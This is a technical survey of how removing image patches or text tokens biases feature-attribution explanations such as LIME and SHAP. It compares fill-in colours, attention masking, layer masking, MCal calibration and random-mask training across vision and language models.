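LIME scores patches by removing them, so a biased response to the fill-in biases the scores. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. Each explanation used 1,000 altered copies of the image. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of top-ranked patches by dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two, which gives a score of about 0.05. The ResNet's lists agreed hardly better than random lists would.

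The ViT's explanations agreed perfectly only because dropping a patch involves no colour. This agreement doesn't mean the explanations are right, since a method that always highlighted the top left corner would also produce perfect agreement.

They therefore also removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. They tried four rankings on each model: one from its own LIME explanation, one from the LIME explanation of the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the LIME explanation of the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On the ViT, the ranking from its own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by the one from the ViT trained with a different seed. The ranking from the ResNet's explanation and the random ranking changed few.

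The ResNet result may be due to bad explanations, or to black patches flipping predictions wherever they are placed, in which case the test couldn't identify a good explanation. The other experiments suggest that both happened. The ViT result is easier to interpret, although an explanation built by dropping patches has an advantage in a test that also drops them. That advantage doesn't explain why the twin's explanation did worse than the model's own, since both were built the same way.

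### How a transformer drops a patch

A vision transformer starts by turning the image into a set of tokens, which are vectors that each represent one patch. Dropping a patch takes one extra step:

1. Cut the image into a 14×14 grid of patches.
2. Convert each patch into a token and add a code for its position in the grid.
3. Delete the tokens of the removed patches.
4. Pass the remaining tokens through the network as usual.

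Jain and colleagues delete patches after adding the position codes, so the remaining patches keep their original positions in the image. If the region to be removed doesn't line up with the patch grid, they drop every patch it touches, which removes slightly more than intended.

The network can run on the smaller set because its attention layers work with any number of tokens. In such a layer, token $i$ collects information $v_j$ from every token $j$ in the set $S$, weighted by scores $s_{ij}$:

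$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j\in S}\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\in S}e^{s_{il}}}\,v_j$$

Suppose three tokens have attention weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third is removed, the other two become 0.625 and 0.375, which again add up to 1. Programmers often get the same result by leaving the token in place and setting its scores to a large negative number, which is called attention masking.

A convolutional network cannot ignore removed pixels. It slides a small filter across the image, and at each position multiplies the pixels under the filter by fixed weights and adds the products. Leaving a pixel out of the sum is the same as setting it to zero, so the filters that detect edges respond to the border of the removed region.

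### Whether dropping tokens is enough

Jain and colleagues also trained new copies of both models with a random half of the patches removed from each training image, an idea they took from the ROAR benchmark. This made the ResNet's predictions much steadier when patches were removed, and its own LIME explanation now beat the other three rankings in the removal test. The ViT behaved almost the same with or without this training. They concluded that vision transformers don't need retraining, which saves computation and means the explanation describes the original model.

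Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found otherwise when they removed random patches from everyday photographs, bone X-rays and pictures of pets, and measured how far a ViT-Base model's probabilities moved from those for the full image. With less than a quarter of the image removed, most removal methods kept the predictions close to the originals. As more was removed, the predictions drifted further, even with attention masking, unless the model had first been fine-tuned on randomly masked images. After fine-tuning, attention masking and zero-valued patches did about equally well.

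One reason for the disagreement may be that Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top class, and probabilities can change a lot without changing the top class. This can't be the whole explanation, because Covert and colleagues report similar results for accuracy. The models and datasets also differed. Dropping tokens avoids the artificial colour, but a transformer trained only on complete images always received 196 tokens during training, so an input of 60 is still unlike its training data.

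This matters less when only one patch is missing at a time. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) dropped each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. If tokens outside the object's bounding box mattered more than those inside, they took it as a sign that the model relied on the background. They checked the results against a second method, which adds noise either to the object or to everything else. The two methods agreed on whether the model relied on the background in about 60% of images for a transformer trained with ordinary labels, and in nearly 80% for one trained without labels, using DINO. So whether a model appears to rely on the background can depend on how the researcher alters the image.

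*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses attention masking to compute Shapley values for a model that answers questions about images. It argues that black pixels still carry information, whereas masking excludes the token entirely. It is less clear here that masking removes all of a patch's information than in Jain and colleagues' procedure, which deletes tokens before the first attention layer. In a vision-language model, an image encoder has usually mixed information between patches before the language model receives any tokens, so masking one token then can leave traces of its patch in the others.

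### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to imitate token dropping in a convolutional network without retraining it. Their method, layer masking, passes the mask through the network along with the image. Each convolutional layer does the following:

1. It sets the removed cells to zero, then fills a strip along the inside edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring cells, until the strip is as wide as the filter.
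2. It applies its ordinary filters.
3. It updates the mask, counting an output cell as kept if at least one cell under the filter was kept.

Near the end, where the network averages over the whole image, it averages over the kept cells only.

Without the filled-in strip, a filter can detect a strong edge that isn't in the photograph. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right returns −200 where a row of pixels with brightness 200 meets a hole filled with zeros. Filling in the strip changes the result at the border to 0.

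The third step keeps outputs that touch the hole, because discarding them all would soon shrink the visible part of the image to nothing. Keeping them makes the hole shrink instead, so later layers partly work on filled-in values. The shape of the hole can still affect the result, though the removed pixels never do.

Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16×16 patches from ImageNet images in three orders and measured the area under the curve of a ResNet-50's accuracy, where higher means that accuracy held up for longer:

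| Fill-in | Random order | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey patches, removing random parts of the image did more damage than removing the most relevant parts first. If the damage came only from lost information, the opposite would be true. It happens because relevant patches tend to be adjacent and merge into one region, while random patches form a crossword-like pattern that affects the classifier more. With layer masking, removing the most relevant parts first did the most damage and removing the least relevant parts first did the least, with random removal in between, as expected.

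It also kept accuracy above 70% with half the patches removed. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* had reported 0.1% accuracy for a ResNet-50 with half the image removed. The test conditions weren't identical, but the fill-in must have caused most of that drop.

Layer masking also improved LIME explanations. On 512 images, Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest and filled the gaps with grey. Accuracy fell to 33% when LIME had used layer masking, compared with 61% for grey and 70% for black. This result is fairly convincing because the test used grey, which should have favoured the explanations built with grey. The layer-masking explanations also matched the object's outline more closely, but that is weaker evidence because a model may be using the background.

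#### Holes in the shape of sunglasses

The shape of a mask can reveal the object it covers. If someone blacks out a pair of sunglasses exactly along its outline, the black patch still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the object in each image and recorded the model's accuracy. They then cut the mask into quarters, moved each to the opposite corner, and measured again. The rearranged mask covers an equal area but no longer has the object's outline. Of the three fill-ins, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the scrambled one, so the model relied least on the mask's shape when layer masking was used.

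Black and grey masks could also lead a researcher to overestimate how much the model needed the bird itself. With the bird blacked out, the model often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, so part of the drop in accuracy came from the mask's colour.

Many modern training recipes place grey squares on the images, and a ResNet-50 trained this way handles large grey areas well. But for classes such as sunglasses, its accuracy fell less when the object was masked with black or grey than with layer masking, which suggests that it was still using the object's outline. Training with randomly placed grey squares does little to prepare a network for a mask that follows the edge of an object.

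### A measure of the bias

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the network's output without changing the input or the network itself. In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when they blacked out other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible.

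They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without removal. If $p(c)$ is the share of complete inputs that the model puts in class $c$, and $p'(c)$ the share after random removal, the bias is the KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)=\sum_c p'(c)\log\frac{p'(c)}{p(c)}$$

Suppose a model calls half of all complete scans healthy and half diseased, and after removal calls 90% healthy. The bias is

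$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.37\text{ nats}$$

This KL divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A shift in predictions from 50/50 to 74/26 gives about 0.12 nats, and a shift from 50/50 to 56/44 gives about 0.007. Jain and colleagues had used the entropy of the predicted classes, which falls when predictions concentrate on a few classes. If the predictions for complete images are spread evenly over all classes, the fall in entropy equals the KL divergence.

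### MCal

The correction, called MCal, works on the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If $z$ is the vector of logits for an input with features removed, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

For $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m\times m$ matrix and $b$ is a vector of $m$ numbers, so a two-class problem needs only six numbers. If black patches always added 2 to the logit for "healthy", a $b$ that subtracted 2 from that logit would remove the bias.

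To find $W$ and $b$, Sridhar and colleagues run the unchanged model on each input twice, once complete and once with random features removed. Let $c$ be the class it predicts for the complete input. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(W,b)=\mathbb E\bigl[-\log \mathrm{softmax}(Wz+b)_c\bigr]$$

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. No true labels are involved. The correction learns to recover the model's own prediction, including when that prediction is wrong.

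The loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one. To see this, write $u=Wz+b$. The loss for one input is then

$$-\log\mathrm{softmax}(u)_c=\log\sum_j e^{u_j}-u_c$$

The first term is a convex function of $u$ and the second is linear. Since $u$ depends linearly on $W$ and $b$, the loss is convex in them as well, and averaging over inputs preserves this. $\blacksquare$

The bias grows as more of the input is removed, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each removal rate. They fit 16 corrections for images, with 0/16 to 15/16 of the patches removed, and ten for text and tables. Each fit takes a few seconds.

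Although the loss is convex, it has no minimum at a removal rate of zero. The target is then the class with the largest logit, so multiplying all the logits by an ever larger number keeps lowering the loss. An exact fit would require every probability to be 0 or 1. In practice, training stops after 5,000 steps.

### Comparison with retraining and other remedies

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. For brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and breast tissue slides (BreakHis), they used a vision transformer and black patches. For two sets of medical exam questions, they used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced words with a placeholder string. For three tables of patient measurements, they used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and replaced values with the column mean. The table gives the bias in nats, with the MCal figures averaged over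 the removal rates:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Other fill-in | Retrained | Built-in masking | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | **0.0007** | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | **0.0088** |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | **0.0043** |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | **0.0009** |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | **0.0090** |
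| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | **0.0050** |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | **0.00002** |
| Cardiotocography | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | **0.0034** |

Retraining left about a tenth as much bias as MCal on the brain scans and nearly matched MCal on PhysioNet. The comparison also favours MCal, because MCal gets a separate correction for each removal rate while a single retrained model handles them all. When Sridhar and colleagues used a single MCal correction for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining. With longer training on the tabular datasets, retraining could sometimes beat even MCal with separate corrections.

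The built-in masking column is relevant to the earlier disagreement about transformers. For the three image datasets, built-in masking means attention masking, following Jain and colleagues. It reduced the bias only slightly on two of the datasets and increased it on the brain scans, so the good results on ImageNet didn't carry over. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values roughly doubled the bias on one tabular dataset and nearly tripled it on another.

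Some of the numbers are hard to explain. For tabular data, Sridhar and colleagues describe both the uncorrected model and the alternative fill-in as using the column mean, but they report different results for the two. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same positive number. This can't change which logit is largest, so the bias should stay the same. It nearly did on seven datasets, but on MedMCQA they report a rise from 0.189 to 0.781. These discrepancies don't directly affect the MCal results, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences.

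### What the measure misses

The KL divergence compares the total number of predictions in each class, so wrong predictions can cancel out. Suppose there are 100 healthy and 100 diseased scans, and the model classifies all the complete scans correctly. If removing patches makes it swap the two classes every time, it still labels 100 scans healthy and 100 diseased, so the bias is zero even though every prediction is wrong.

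The measure can also penalise a model that has learned from random masks to make the best possible prediction from any subset of features. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and we remove the whole image. The best prediction for every scan is then a 60% chance of "healthy". But the measure counts only the top class, which is now "healthy" every time, so the predicted shares go from 60/40 to 100/0 and the bias is $\log(1/0.6)=0.51$ nats.

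MCal's fitting procedure gives it an advantage on this measure. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so the average corrected probability of each class equals its share among the predictions for complete inputs. Because the measure uses top classes instead of probabilities, this doesn't guarantee zero bias, but it tends to reduce the bias at every removal rate.

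Accuracy is a better check, because it depends on whether each individual prediction is correct. Sridhar and colleagues plotted accuracy for the brain scans, one set of exam questions and one tabular dataset, and MCal improved it at every removal rate. So on those datasets the correction does more than balance the totals.

The evidence about explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency with MCal, meaning that the model's confidence fell less when only the top-ranked patches remained. But MCal trains the output to match the prediction for the complete image, so confidence should fall less whichever patches remain. Testing a random ranking with and without MCal would show how much of the gain came from better explanations. Confidence also fell less when the top-ranked patches were removed. Sridhar and colleagues count this as robustness, but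 under the usual interpretation of comprehensiveness, a smaller drop indicates a worse explanation.

### Whether the corrected model is still the one being explained

Retraining changes which features a network uses. A classifier that recognised dogs by their faces may learn to use paws once half its training images have no face, and an explanation of the retrained network would then highlight paws that the original didn't use. MCal can't introduce new features in this way, because its only information about an image's content is the original model's logits. It gives the same corrected output for any two altered images that have the same logits and removal rate, so it also can't restore a distinction that the black patches have removed from the logits.

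If the correction only adds a constant to the explained logit at each removal rate, then by symmetry every feature's Shapley value changes by the same amount. The correction can therefore remove a large bias in the predictions without changing a feature ranking based on logits. The ranking can change only if the correction rescales or mixes the logits through $W$, or if the explanation uses probabilities, which respond unevenly to an offset.

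The corrected probabilities also mean something different from the original ones. They estimate how likely the model is to choose a class once it has the whole picture, which is reasonable to explain but isn't the model's confidence in that class. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 60% on every complete photograph that shares a certain patch. A surrogate trained on the model's full probabilities would return 60% for the patch alone. MCal trains only on the winning class, which is "dog" every time, so it would ideally return close to 100%.

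Sridhar and colleagues also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, on a question whose answer options included the drug cyclophosphamide. After the correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a classic sign of poisoning by that drug. The researchers describe the change as only potentially meaningful and call for review by medical experts and further tests of fidelity. The fidelity tests are needed because an expert could confirm that hematuria is the right clue but not that the model used it.

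If a hospital's scans sometimes arrive with black areas, explanations need to describe the uncorrected model that the hospital runs. If black patches away from a tumour change that model's diagnosis to "healthy", the model has a fault, and an explanation computed after MCal would hide it.

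## Words deleted from text classifiers

Text has no neutral value like grey in an image. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting most of a review leaves fragments that nobody would write. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares several ways of removing words and gives a new argument for why unfamiliar inputs make an explanation less reliable.

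### What users expect an explanation to tell them

Hase and colleagues argue that when a single trained model's output falls after words are replaced, the replacement is plainly the cause. Asking what the model would have predicted if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data. They therefore think the usual complaint, that removal mixes the effect of lost information with the effect of an unfamiliar input, is too weak.

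Their own argument starts from users' expectations. People who read that a word was important assume that the model learned from its training data to treat that word as evidence. If the score depends on something else, the explanation is "socially misaligned" (a term they take from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg), meaning that it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

Suppose BERT, a language model, is trained to label single words as positive or negative. An explanation then scores each word by replacing it with the mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, so every score depends on the model's output for that token. The labelled data contain no mask tokens, so they don't determine this output. It depends largely on the model's prior (the tendencies it had before this training), its random initialisation and the training settings.

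Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that both rate "superb" 95% positive and "dreadful" 95% negative. The first rates the mask token 50% positive, so each word scores 45 points. The second rates it 90% positive, so "superb" scores 5 points and "dreadful" scores 85. The classifiers agree on both words, but the second one's scores make "dreadful" look far more important than "superb".

The distribution-shift argument can apply even when only one token changes. It requires that the training data don't determine the model's output on the altered input, and that the resulting effect is large enough to matter relative to the attribution score. It hardly applies to deleting "very" from "a very good film", which leaves an ordinary phrase. Agreement between training runs wouldn't rule out the problem, because a shared prior can push every run the same way. The problem is also one of degree,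 since random initialisation affects predictions on ordinary text too.

### Five ways to remove a word

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Hase and colleagues compared five fill-ins:

- the mask token;
- a vector of zeros in place of the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model;
- attention masking, as in the vision transformers above;
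- deletion, which makes the text shorter;
- an average of the model's predictions over words that a second language model finds plausible in the gap, a form of conditional fill-in.

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies whether a sentence from a film review is positive. In SNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Since the fill-ins all replaced the same tokens, the researchers took a larger fall to mean a less familiar input.

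The mask token and attention masking did best. On SST-2, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than attention masking did. The mask token's good result makes sense because both models learned language by predicting masked words.

Averaging over plausible words was often more than 10 points worse than the best fill-in, which is odd because this method should produce the most natural text. The set-up may explain part of the gap, since a majority vote over ten random masks will usually beat a prediction from a single mask. Hase and colleagues took such a vote for each text with the other four fill-ins, but averaging was so slow that they used only one mask.

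Their remedy is random-mask training, which they call counterfactual training. Each batch contains every text twice, once complete and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Both copies have the same label, even if the missing words determined it. The proof for random masks above shows why this is acceptable.

For BERT on SNLI, this training improved accuracy on the altered texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between fill-ins. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. It fell most, by 1.5 points, on Evidence Inference, a set of questions about medical trials, and did not fall on the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

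### Searching for the best set of words

With a model that can handle missing words, one can look directly for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues proposed a method called Parallel Local Search:

1. Choose a random set of words of the permitted size and compute its score.
2. Swap one word in the set for one outside it, and keep swapping until the result is a set not yet tried.
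3. Keep the new set only if its score is better.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Ten such searches share a limit of 1,000 model runs, and the best set they find becomes the explanation. LIME had the same limit, as did random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best one. The table gives results in percentage points for BERT models with random-mask training, averaged over several set sizes. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

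| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.1 | 15.4 | **14.2** | 75.3 | 84.6 | **86.2** |
| BoolQ | −1.6 | −2.5 | **−3.5** | 36.3 | 31.6 | **47.8** |
| Evidence Inference | −14.9 | −12.7 | **−20.3** | 34.0 | 26.5 | **38.7** |
| FEVER | 0.4 | −1.2 | **−3.7** | 22.1 | 18.8 | **24.1** |
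| MultiRC | −5.9 | −6.0 | **−9.8** | **28.6** | 22.2 | 27.0 |

A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text. Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, did worse than LIME in nearly every case, as did integrated gradients. On SST-2 sentences short enough to try every possible set of words, local search found the best sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness.

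Local search has an advantage because it optimises the score used to compare the methods. Random search has the same advantage, so local search's lead over random search shows that it searches better. Local search's lead over LIME shows only that LIME doesn't find the sets with the best scores. Whether those sets are the best explanations depends on whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure how good an explanation is.

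Explanations generally scored worse on the models trained with random masks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, random search reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 with standard training and 31.6 with random masks. Hase and colleagues conclude that words whose removal sharply lowers a model's confidence are easier to find when the resulting text is unfamiliar to the model. A high score on a standard model may therefore be due in large part to what replaces the removed words.

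These experiments don't directly test whether explanations depend on the random seed. The confidence intervals provide limited, indirect evidence, since they reflect variation in both the sample of texts and the seed. After random-mask training, the intervals for LIME's comprehensiveness were narrower on all five datasets, and the intervals for its sufficiency were narrower on three. But comprehensiveness was also lower, so it had less room to vary.

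### Masking, retraining and ranking again

Instead of training one model for all patterns of missing words, one can train a new model after each round of removal. The ROAR benchmark does this for images, and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text. They also fixed a weakness, which their example "The movie is great. I really liked it." makes clear. If the explanation correctly picks "great" and someone masks it, a retrained model can use "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high, and a correct explanation appears to have failed. Their version, Recursive ROAR, updates the ranking as it goes:

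1. Train a model and score every token in every text.
2. Replace the top 10% with the mask token and train a new model on the masked texts.
3. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, and mask the next 10%.
4. Repeat until every token is masked, and compare the accuracy at each step with that of models trained on randomly masked texts.

The artificial test data had 16 features, of which four carried the same information about the label and 12 carried none. Recursive ROAR removed the four informative features first, as it should, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

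To summarise a whole curve in one number, they measure the area between it and the curve for random masking. With $p_i$ for performance under the explanation at step $i$, $b_i$ for performance under random masking, $b_I$ for performance with everything masked, and $\Delta x_i$ for the step size,

$$\mathrm{RACU}=\frac{\sum_i \tfrac12\Delta x_i\,[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})]}{\sum_i \tfrac12\Delta x_i\,[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)]}$$

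The score is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the explanation, divided by the same area for an ideal explanation whose first step removes everything useful. A score of zero means the explanation does no better than random masking. Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% with none, half and all of the tokens masked, and an explanation gives 90%, 55% and 50%. The area is 7.5 for this explanation and 20 for the ideal one, so the score is 37.5%.

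Madsen and colleagues tested four attribution methods on eight datasets with RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older kind of network. No method did best in every case, and one that does well on one model and task may fail on another. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 57% for RoBERTa and −14% for the LSTM. On a synthetic reasoning task that requires combining three facts, plain gradients scored 34% for RoBERTa, while integrated gradients scored −28% despite needing 50 times as many gradient calculations.

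Retraining was meant to bring masked texts into the model's training distribution, but the 2021 experiments did not test this statistically. When all the words were masked, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common class, except on SNLI, where the second sentence was never masked. The masks can also reveal the label. For example, if "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, a review in which "bad" is still visible must be positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can only make an explanation look worse than it is.

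The more basic limitation is that every step trains a new model, so the score measures how well an attribution method suits an architecture and a dataset, not whether an explanation of a particular deployed model is right.

### One model trained for testing

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) returns to a single model. Half of each training batch is left complete. In the other half, each text has randomly chosen tokens masked, at a rate drawn for that text uniformly between 0% and 100%. The fidelity test works like Recursive ROAR without the retraining. It masks the top-ranked tokens, recomputes the ranking, masks more, and compares the fall in performance with the fall from random masking.

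They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. They then tested whether the model could handle masked text by masking every token, which still allows a model to predict the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning and about as well after masked fine-tuning.

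Nobody knows what the right performance would be on partly masked texts, so the evaluation used a statistical test called MaSF. It records how the values inside the network are distributed for randomly masked validation texts, and calculates how unusual the values are for texts masked according to an explanation. The second step is needed because an explanation may remove words in patterns that random masks seldom produce. Only the models with masked fine-tuning consistently passed.

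Passing means the test found no sign of a shift, which doesn't prove there was none. The test can also raise false alarms. On a few datasets, it flagged completely masked texts even though the models handled them correctly, probably because few validation texts had been completely masked.

Madsen and colleagues concluded that methods based on masking tokens were consistently the most faithful, but their scores for RoBERTa support a narrower claim. In the table, "signed" scores distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it, and "absolute" scores give only the size of the effect.

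| Method | SST-2, absolute | SST-2, signed | Two-fact reasoning, absolute | Two-fact reasoning, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40% | – | 96% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 45% | 106% | 98% | 136% |
| Masking one token at a time | 55% | 171% | 96% | 136% |

On SST-2, masking one token at a time scores higher than the gradient methods, but keeping the attribution signs raises masking's score much more than switching from gradients to masking does. On the reasoning task, masking has no advantage. Signed scores can exceed 100% because removing only the words that support the right answer can push the model towards the wrong answer, which is worse than having no information.

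### Removing tokens from large language models

BERT and RoBERTa were pre-trained with a mask token, but the large language models behind chatbots learn by predicting the next token and usually have no mask token. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often altered film-review sentences were out-of-distribution for Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They counted a sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the general-purpose version of the model, 93% to 98.5% of sentences with mask tokens were out-of-distribution, depending on which attribution method was used to choose the words. When the words were erased instead, the range was 20% to 81%.

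The figures were all below 3% for a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, but its predictions on such sentences aren't necessarily reliable. RoBERTa's failure on fully masked text shows that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model unprepared for missing words, and fine-tuning may also have made Gemma less sensitive to how likely a sentence is.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead have a second language model rewrite the top-ranked words so that the prediction changes. The fewer words it has to rewrite, the better the explanation. Most of the rewritten sentences were in-distribution for both versions of Gemma, but the result also depends on how well the second model rewrites.

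The broadest recent comparison is by Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*. They tested attention and gradient explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets of 500 texts each. They kept each explanation's top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts that would not suggest a label. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation should score about 50%.

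Switching between deletion and replacement sometimes reversed the result. For Llama 3.2 on an SNLI-based task, attention's win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it was 77% with both. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention, switching moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little normal text.

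With deletion, explanations beat random sets of words less than 50% of the time in 18 of 56 cases, mostly for gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call all of these worse than random, but about half were between 45% and 50%, where an uninformative explanation could easily score. Comparing with random sets cancels damage that the removal method does to all sets equally, but not damage that depends on which words remain. For GPT-2, an older model, attention beat random sets 60% of the time with deletion, but only 13% of the time when a token for unknown words replaced the removed words.

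Agreement between the two fill-ins is some evidence, but both produce odd text. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, replacement turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an". The results also depend on the prompt, since changing the instructions moved GPT-2's win rate for attention on SST-2 from 73% to 43%. With the first prompt, the model was right only 52% of the time on a two-way choice.

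Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different flaw in tests that use "soft" removal. These tests keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, and set its embedding to zero otherwise. A method with high average scores therefore keeps more of the text, and can look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, if two tokens score 0.81 and 0.49, the expected share is 65%. Setting $\alpha=\tfrac12$ changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.7, which raises the share to 80%.

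This correction makes the comparison fairer but leaves the distribution shift in place, because each draw leaves a token either intact or entirely zero, and zero vectors were among the worse replacements for BERT. With the correction, no attribution method was consistently best at picking words that suffice for the prediction in Llama and Mistral models.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered language models' performance, especially when they had to find facts in a long text. The models may have used those tokens to keep track of context, or they may have done worse because the altered text was unlike their training data.

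### The price of a specially trained model

Random-mask training is practical for someone building a new classifier. It roughly doubles the training work, and in the experiments above it reduced accuracy little or not at all. The builder can then deploy the same model that the explanations describe, which avoids the usual objection to retraining.

Fine-tuning a model that is already in use produces a different model. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, accept this and fine-tune a copy only for testing. They train the copy on inputs with random parts masked, up to a fixed limit, and the test never removes more than that limit at once. If the limit is 10 tokens and the explanation contains 40, the test removes random groups of at most 10 from the 40 and averages the results. To evaluate the test, they added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so they knew the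 correct ranking of the explanations by quality. Their test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did for images, time series and text.

Basu and Chakraborty object that such a test shows how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood altered inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know how faithful it is to the model as deployed. Their own test, like the MCal correction by Sridhar and colleagues, does not change the model, but the test's results then depend on what replaces the deleted words.

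The experiments with masked fine-tuning did not cover models that predict the next token. Madsen and colleagues expect that mask support would be harder to add to these models, but they suggest that a model that follows instructions might only need a prompt explaining that a marker such as "redacted" stands for missing text. Anyone relying on this would first have to check that the model treats the marker as a gap and that the redaction itself doesn't influence its output.

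## Eleven ways to blank out pixels: how the choice changes which method wins

Researchers can blank out part of a photograph in many ways, but a typical evaluation uses one or two of them and reports a single ranking of attribution methods. In *Back to the Baseline*, Agustin Picard, Thibaut Boissin and colleagues checked whether the ranking survives a change of fill-in. They used 11:

- a single colour, which could be zero, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the dataset, or the mean colour of the image itself;
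- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- a version of the image with either the strengths or the positions of its wave patterns scrambled.

They scored about 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Changing the fill-in greatly altered the ranking of the methods in the deletion test but had little effect on it in the insertion test. When they repeated the comparison on a vision transformer with nine fill-ins, the deletion ranking was just as unreliable, and the insertion ranking was less stable than it had been for the ResNet-50. Anyone promoting a new attribution method could therefore look for a fill-in that makes it win the deletion test.

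### The same problem in a linear model

The fill-in value can change which method wins even for a linear model with two features. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+x_2$ and take the input $(1,3)$, where the output is 5. If removed features are set to 0, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 3, so the deletion test favours methods that rank $x_2$ first. If $x_1$ is still replaced with 0 but $x_2$ is replaced with 2.5, removing $x_1$ still lowers the output by 2, but removing $x_2$ lowers it by only 0.5, so the test favours methods that rank $x_1$ first.

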